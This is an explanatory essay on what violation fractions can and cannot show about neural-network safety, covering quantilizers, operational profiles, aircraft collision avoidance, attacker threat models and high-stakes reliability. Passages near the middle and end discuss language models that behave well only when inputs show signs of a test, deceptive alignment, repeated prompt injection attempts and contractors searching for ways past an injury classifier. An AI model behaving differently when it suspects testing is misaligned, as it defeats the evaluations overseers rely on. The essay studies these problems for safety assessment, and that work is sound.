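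Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which limits how strongly a system selects among actions. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top share $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

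A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction $q$ of actions in a base distribution, has an expected cost at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the examples of 10 times the cost for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. If the base distribution is human behavior and people take a catastrophic action in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% does so in at most one out of 10,000, even if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. No other method that multiplies each action's base probability by at most $1/q$ achieves a higher expected utility, because a quantilizer already gives the best-ranked actions as much probability as that limit allows.

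The guarantee depends on what the stated objective leaves out. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Carey divides the true reward into a stated part and an unstated part, and assumes that the unstated part averages at least $-k$ over human demonstrations. If the unstated part is never positive, it lowers a quantilizer's true reward by at most $k/q$ on average. But if it can be hugely positive for some actions and hugely negative for others, these values may cancel out in the demonstrations, and the quantilizer may keep only the harmful actions. In that case, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

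Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a pinball game, the player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring demonstrations. They beat a full optimiser on the true objective in all three tasks. In a task with a hopping robot, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games, which is very little to learn from.

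Quantilizers also behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row, because the density ratios multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten particular actions in succession, and a person would take each with probability one tenth. The person would cause the catastrophe once in ten billion attempts, but a quantilizer that uses the top 10% may take each action with certainty and cause it every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

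### When the test misses the inputs that occur

Much of the work on robots and other controllers, such as *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020), measures the violation fraction as a share of the input area, which amounts to assuming a uniform distribution. Sensor readings in deployment are rarely uniform. If each of five readings is spread uniformly over only one tenth of its range, the density ratio reaches $10^5$. A violation fraction of $10^{-6}$ then means only that the failure probability is at most 10%. The ratio grows exponentially with the number of readings.

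A uniform fraction can also overstate the risk of failure. If every violating input combines readings that never occur together, the failure probability is zero, however large the fraction.

Experiments with robots show that the fraction is only sometimes a good guide to how often a system fails. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) examined the most successful controllers from several training runs and found that the violation rate for the same property was about 9.3% in one run and 0% in another. It concludes that violation rate and success rate are not necessarily related. But in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the controller with the lowest violation rate also had fewer collisions.

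A tester can learn more by checking where the violations lie. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) compared controllers for a surgical robot. The mean violation rate was 3.07% for one trained with safety requirements and 27% for one trained without them. The paper also plotted the safer controller's violating states beside the states it visited in 1,000 runs. If the two sets barely overlap, the 3.07% overstates the risk in ordinary operation, although 1,000 runs can easily miss a rare visit to a violating state.

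The alternative is to measure the fraction under a realistic distribution from the start. Zhao recommends matching the test distribution to the system's operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. Mangal and colleagues accept that the real-world distribution in their definition will usually be unknown. They suggest using a standard distribution instead and argue that the result is still informative. The result may help compare networks, but without a limit on the density ratio, it does not estimate the failure rate.

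### Taking the most pessimistic distribution

When the deployment distribution is unknown, a tester can consider a whole set of plausible distributions and report the worst result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a proposal that first appeared in November 2025, do this for noise added to images. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier $h$, their measure is

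$$\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{W}}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is a set of permitted noise distributions.

The result depends heavily on which distributions this set contains. If it contains every distribution on the allowed perturbations, one of them puts all its weight on a single violation, and the measure becomes worst-case robustness. If it contains only distributions with a density ratio of at most $C$ relative to uniform noise, the highest violation fraction is exactly $C$ times the fraction under uniform noise, capped at 100%.

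Wang and colleagues use noise made of several Gaussian clusters. In the main version, a small network sets the position, spread and weight of each cluster, based on the image and its correct label. They train this network to make the classifier's errors more likely, then measure the classifier's accuracy on new images under the learned noise. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, counting only images that it labels correctly without noise.

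| Largest change to each colour value | Correct under uniform noise | Correct under learned noise | Correct under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 96.77% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 90.98% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 76.27% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, the average violation fraction rises about 13-fold, from 0.70% to 9.02%. The learned noise must therefore make some perturbations at least about 13 times as likely as uniform noise does. Accuracy drops more on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where it falls from 95.17% to 53.20% at 16/255.

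These accuracies are higher than the minimum the definition requires, because training found a bad distribution but not the worst one. In a simpler version, only the weights of the clusters depended on the label and nothing depended on the image. The main version could in principle reproduce any noise that the simpler one produces, yet the simpler one lowered accuracy further, to 86.51% at 8/255. The true minimum at that limit is therefore no higher than 86.51%, and could be much lower. Noise that depended only on the image was the least harmful of the four versions at all three limits, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence on the image and label consistently gives more conservative results.

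### Inputs that depend on each other

The bound $C\,P(V)$ applies to each input separately, so whether successive inputs are related affects when failures happen but not their average number per day. In the earlier example, with an average of 100 failures a day, the probability of a day without any failure would be about $10^{-44}$ if inputs were independent. Now suppose that each violation persists for 1,000 consecutive inputs, as it might when a camera keeps filming the same scene. The system then has one run of 1,000 failures every ten days on average, and about 90% of days pass without any. A week-long trial could easily pass without a failure, and a backup that tolerates isolated errors would not handle a long run of them.

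The problem is greater when the network is a controller. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a controller's actions shape the distribution of states it encounters. Small errors can therefore build up into a failure even if the controller is robust at every step.

A controller can also steer a system towards the controller's own violations. For example, a robot on a flat floor might halve its distance to a target at every step. Each step squeezes its possible positions into a quarter of the area, which multiplies their density by four. After ten steps, the density ratio relative to a uniform distribution is $4^{10}$, or just over a million. If a patch of violations around the target fills only about a millionth of the floor, nearly every run could end inside it. Many controllers are designed to bring a system close to a target, so high density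 ratios are common in control.

Aircraft collision avoidance shows why checks on single decisions are not enough. For the ACAS Xu networks, researchers usually verify properties of a single advisory. But a bad advisory may do no harm if the next one corrects it a second later, and a series of advisories that each look acceptable may still end in a collision.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses whole encounters instead. The method starts from every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. It works out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. The method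 rounds the state before running the networks to keep the number of cases finite.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these generous assumptions, they found encounters in which the original system, without rounding, leads to a collision. They could prove the version with rounding safe, but only under stricter assumptions about the speed of the aircraft carrying the system.

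### Inputs that reveal a test

A language model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or a simulated tool. If it causes harm only when those signs are absent, it can pass every test and still fail regularly in use. In terms of the bound, the reference distribution gives almost no weight to the inputs on which the model fails.

Any feature that separates test inputs from real ones sets a minimum for $C$. Suppose that 99% of real inputs show no signs of a test, but only one test input in 10,000 shows none. Inputs without such signs are 9,900 times as likely in deployment as in the test, so $C$ must be at least 9,900. A violation fraction of $10^{-6}$ can therefore limit the failure probability to about 1% at best. If every test input shows signs of a test, the fraction sets no useful limit.

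Failing to find a distinguishing feature doesn't prove that $C$ is small, because the model may respond to one the tester missed. Taking test inputs from records of real use removes many of these features, but a simulated tool or an unusual reply later in the conversation can still reveal the test.

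## When can a violation fraction carry a safety argument, and when does it mislead?

A violation fraction can support a claim that random failures will be rare, as long as the test inputs resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. On its own, it can't show that an attacker will fail or that a catastrophe will never happen. Those claims need other evidence, such as how much effort it takes to find a failure or a limit on the harm one failure can do.

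### The parts of a safety argument

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write a safety case, a document that explains why they believe a system is safe. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a common format in which arguments link each claim to narrower claims, and finally to evidence. The claim "this vehicle is acceptably safe" might rest on "the vehicle meets all its safety requirements", which might rest on "the network misclassifies at most one input in 10,000".

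Each claim also depends on a threat model, which describes who or what might cause a failure and what they can do. For example, a million random draws without a violation are useful evidence if inputs in deployment are drawn from the same distribution, but they show almost nothing about safety against an attacker who can use the score's gradient to search for violations.

| Claim | Threat model | What the argument needs besides the fraction |
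|---|---|---|
| Random failures stay below a tolerated rate | Nobody chooses inputs to cause failures | Data on which inputs occur in use |
| An attacker cannot cause a failure | Someone chooses inputs, within a stated budget | A proof for every input the attacker can submit, or tests by equally capable attackers |
| No catastrophic failure will happen | Any input may occur during the whole period of use | A limit on the harm from each failure |

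### The case for tolerating some violations

Mangal and colleagues argue that many networks get their inputs from ordinary real-world processes, and that few practical networks could meet a requirement covering every pair of nearby inputs. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training such a network to be perfect is almost certainly infeasible, and a network large enough to work well is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to sell the car, and knowing that violations exist doesn't help.

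Zhao assigns worst-case robustness to security, where someone is looking for a violation, and the violation fraction to safety, where it is enough to keep risk at an acceptable level. This division is less clear in practice, because a system that can cause accidents may also attract attackers.

The tolerated rate also needs the right unit. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control, from those that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. A network that fails on one input in a million will fail on average about once every 28 hours if it processes ten images a second, but once in a million years if it handles one emergency a year.

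### Failure rates from an operational profile

Dong and colleagues estimate how often a classifier will fail in use from its operational profile. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the region into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Use collected data to estimate the probability $Q(A_i)$ that an input in use falls into cell $A_i$.
3. Estimate the share $p_i$ of each cell that the network misclassifies.
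4. Combine the cells into an overall failure probability:

$$Q(V)=\sum_i Q(A_i)\,p_i.$$

In a test problem with two inputs, the unit square was divided into 62,500 cells. The average share of misclassified inputs was 0.298% when every cell counted equally, but 0.489% when each cell was weighted by how often inputs fell in it. The second figure is higher because most errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

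However, the same network misclassified 1.80% of the test points, nearly four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues interpret the low error rates within cells as evidence of robustness. This explanation seems incomplete, because if the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the same failure probability. One likely cause of the gap is how the method handles cells that contain no data. It treats the majority vote of the network's own answers as the correct label for such a cell, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong counts as error-free.

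The reported uncertainty may also be too small. Dong and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence, but the variance they list would put the limit at 0.88% by their own formula. (Their figures would agree if the listed variances were really standard deviations.)

For images, there are far too many cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues instead compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate from these how common it is, and test small neighbourhoods around a sample of images. Their method gives no information about inputs unlike any in the collected data. They also acknowledge that the data may not represent real use, because developers often collect training sets with similar numbers of examples from each class, however common the classes are.

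### From the network to the whole system

A network's failure doesn't always cause an accident, because other parts of the system may prevent one. Dong and colleagues account for this with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that lead to an accident. They apply it to an underwater vehicle that inspects structures such as pipelines and might come too close to one it has misclassified.

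As a simplified example, suppose that a collision requires both a misclassification, with a probability of one in 1,000, and the failure of a separate sonar alarm, with a probability of one in 10,000. If the two faults are independent, the probability of a collision is one in ten million. An attacker who can cause the misclassification at will raises that probability to one in 10,000. The violation fraction is the same in both cases, but the fault tree should use it only when there is no attacker.

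The tolerated accident rate has to come from outside the analysis. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the system with human performance, and cite a French rule that new railway technology must be at least as safe as comparable existing systems. For underwater inspection, they suspect that accident records for human divers and operators are too sparse for such a comparison.

Defending a network against worst-case inputs can weaken a claim about its random failures. When Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a ground robot's traffic-sign detector, its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that losing this much accuracy on ordinary inputs may make the robot less reliable in use.

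The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), expects developers to show that an AI system performs its function safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions it is designed for. The evidence includes representative data, robustness tests, and monitoring after deployment for changes in the data and for cyber threats. EASA also asks whether the tests cover abnormal and edge-case conditions. The effort should match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system, but EASA's summary of this approach sets no numerical limit on failures. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

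An operational domain defines which inputs may occur but not how often, so a developer who wants to claim a failure rate also needs an operational profile. Even the domain can be difficult to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA gives no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes a method.

### When someone is trying to cause a failure

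In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that researchers need to describe a realistic attacker's goals, knowledge of the system and available inputs before they choose a measure of security. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or distort the video to avoid automatic detection, as long as it remains watchable.

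These attackers don't need to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues found no real-world example of an attacker who needed changes to be unnoticeable. They point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A certificate for small changes to an image of the sign would not cover this. A worst-case guarantee can therefore mislead in the same way as a violation fraction if the region it covers leaves out inputs that the attacker can use.

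The violation fraction is the right measure against an attacker who submits ordinary inputs until one causes an error, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". Defences that reduce ordinary accuracy make this attack easier. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Robey and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error rate on unperturbed images from 5.6% to 15.6%, so an attacker would have to try about six images on average instead of 18.

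Gilmer and colleagues disagree about whether a larger volume of errors makes a classifier easier to attack for attackers with more knowledge. Most of them expect that it does, but one, Ian Goodfellow, argues that the volume is usually irrelevant and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, work repeatedly and carry over to other networks.

Goodfellow's view fits the extreme cases better, because the violations in the linear box are much easier to find than those behind the signature backdoor, even though they are far rarer. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker reliably found errors even though the network's test error was below $10^{-8}$.

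### One attempt or many

A claim about attackers should state how many attempts they can make. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email. If tests on many tasks show an average success rate of 1% for a single attempt, the success rate after repeated attempts depends on how the single-attempt rate varies between tasks.

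| Independent attempts per task | Every task has a 1% risk per attempt | Half the tasks have a 2% risk, the rest none | 1% of tasks always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 1% |

If attempts are independent and each task's risk stays fixed, a given average success rate on the first attempt leads to the most success over repeated attempts when every task is equally vulnerable. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than that. A developer therefore can't calculate the success rate after 100 attempts from the rate after one, and needs to measure both.

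A low success rate for each task can still mean many successful attacks. If an attacker hides instructions on a page that 100,000 users' assistants read, a 1% success rate means the attack works on about 1,000 of them.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds at most 1% of the time. If every attempt has the same chance of success, that chance must be no higher than about one in 10,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test attacks without a success. The developer could also limit the number of attempts, for example by blocking an account after several suspicious inputs, although an attacker may have more than one account.

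These calculations hold only if the test attacks are as good as the real ones. The success rate covers only attacks the testers thought of, so a new type of attack could succeed much more often.

### How long it takes to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a system to continue short stories without introducing injuries (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier blocked it if the estimated risk of an injury was too high. The researchers counted any injury the classifier let through as a failure, and measured both the failure rate on ordinary text and how long people took to find a failure.

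The researchers set the classifier to be very cautious. It blocked any continuation it scored above about 0.2%, and so rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This barely affected story quality, because the language model could propose another sentence.

They then trained new versions of the classifier on failures that contractors had found. Some contractors wrote these unaided, while others used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that lowered it. The researchers also used GPT-3, a language model, to paraphrase some of the failures.

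| Measure | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed injuries in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The test on ordinary text covered about 100,000 story excerpts, and each classifier missed an injury in two of them, or roughly one in 50,000. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from eight times lower to nearly four times higher, so the test could have failed to detect even a tenfold improvement. The time measurements did show an improvement, but only against attacks similar to those used in training.

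The two measures also suggest very different levels of safety. At ten seconds per excerpt, a person checking random excerpts would need about 140 hours to find one failure. With the tool, a person needs less than half an hour, even after adversarial training. At that speed, ten people working eight hours each could find about 185 failures a day.

The complete system may be harder to attack than the search times suggest, because contractors could write both the story and its continuation. In use, the language model writes the continuation, so an attacker would have to get it to produce a suitable sentence. Many of the failures were borderline. In one found after adversarial training, a character in the afterlife sees her father, which only implies that he has died. But the researchers' own attacks on the classifiers found failures that described injuries directly.

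This evidence supports the claim that the filter rarely misses an injury in ordinary stories, but it doesn't rule out that a determined person could get one past the filter.

### When one failure is too many

Ziegler and colleagues study high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure during deployment. They imagine a developer who can pay people to check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training but not the hundreds of millions produced in deployment. If people check 30,000 random outputs and find no failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. Over 300 million outputs, that still allows up to 30,000 failures.

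A stronger claim needs far more testing. Suppose that a system will process $M$ independent inputs, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any failure. The failure probability per input must then be at most about $0.05/M$. By the $3/N$ rule, demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes

$$N\approx\frac{3}{0.05/M}=60M$$

random inputs without a failure. The test must therefore be about 60 times as long as the deployment, even if its inputs perfectly match those in use.

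A safety argument based on a violation fraction is much easier to make when the harm from each failure is limited. Suppose that an AI system handles 300 million payments, and a separate program rejects any payment above $100. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would then put at most $3 million at risk on average. Without that limit, the same failure rate would not bound the total loss, because a single payment could be enormous.

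If an attacker can cause repeated failures, the system also needs a limit on total losses. Neither limit helps if a program cannot measure or stop the harm in time. A developer then needs a proof that such failures can't happen, or some other safeguard that doesn't depend on the network.

### Models that misbehave only on rare inputs

AI alignment researchers worry about models that behave well in almost every test but cause serious harm on a few inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that a model may process many more inputs in use than in training, and that inputs rare in training may become common. They consider deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when clues suggest it is in training, especially difficult.

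Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this by estimating the probability of a catastrophic action under a very broad distribution, one that gives some probability to every input that could occur in use. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident, because ordinary mistakes could otherwise account for most of the estimate.

Even a very low estimate would give little reassurance. Suppose the inputs typical of real use have a combined probability of only $10^{-12}$ under the broad distribution, and the model misbehaves on all of them and nowhere else. The violation fraction is then $10^{-12}$, although the model misbehaves constantly in use. Even if these inputs occur in use with the same relative frequencies as under the broad distribution, limiting misbehaviour to one input in a million would require a violation fraction of at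 most $10^{-18}$. That is a billion times smaller than any probability Wu and Hilton tested their methods on.

The proposal could still be useful, because methods that don't need an example of the failure could in principle reveal a dangerous trigger that no search could find. A high estimate would be a reason not to deploy the model, but a low one would be weak evidence of safety unless the tester knew how much probability the broad distribution gave to the inputs the model would get in real use.

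### Choosing a model by its fraction

A developer who picks the model with the lowest violation fraction may pick the one that is easiest to attack, as the comparison of adversarial training methods in PRBench showed.

The better choice depends partly on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by $c$ and raises accuracy under attack by $g$. If attacks make up a share $a$ of all inputs and every error costs the same, the defence is worthwhile when

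$$a\,g>(1-a)\,c,\qquad\text{so when}\qquad a>\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Gilmer and colleagues discuss a defence that is worthwhile only when attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs. We can calculate a similar threshold for two CIFAR-10 networks from Robey and colleagues, one trained adversarially and the other trained on the conditional value at risk. The share of images on which the network was robust to 99% of perturbations was about six percentage points lower with adversarial training, but performance under attack was 46 points higher. If we count an ordinary image as a success only when the network is robust to 99% of its perturbations, adversarial training is the better choice once attacks exceed about 12% of inputs.

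That threshold falls sharply if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones. If they do 100 times as much harm, adversarial training is better once attacks make up more than about 0.13% of inputs. The share of attacks is also unlikely to stay fixed, because people have more reason to attack a system once they know attacks succeed.

### Training against the fraction

A violation fraction can also mislead if the developer has used it to train or select the network. Gilmer and colleagues relate adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

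Selecting networks by their test results can by itself produce a false safety claim. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 networks, each with a violation fraction of 0.5%, and tests each on 1,000 random inputs. Each network has only a 0.7% chance of showing no violations, but about seven of the 1,000 will show none. By the $3/N$ rule, the developer would wrongly conclude that all seven have violation fractions below 0.3%.

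Testing the chosen network on new random inputs gives a valid estimate of its violation fraction under the test distribution, however the developer trained it. The estimate doesn't show that other properties, such as robustness to attack, improved along with the fraction.

New inputs are not enough if the estimate depends on assumptions about the network. For example, training that flattens the score could reduce a multi-level splitting estimate to zero without removing any violations.

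Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its estimated probability of rare failures. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, as in adversarial training. With methods that use the model's internal values, it might also reduce failures that nobody has found. But one such method, quadratic logit decomposition, assumes that two parts of those values are independent, and training could lower the estimate by making that assumption less accurate rather than by reducing failures. A developer who trains against such an estimate should check the result with a different method, ideally one that makes no assumptions about the model's internal values.
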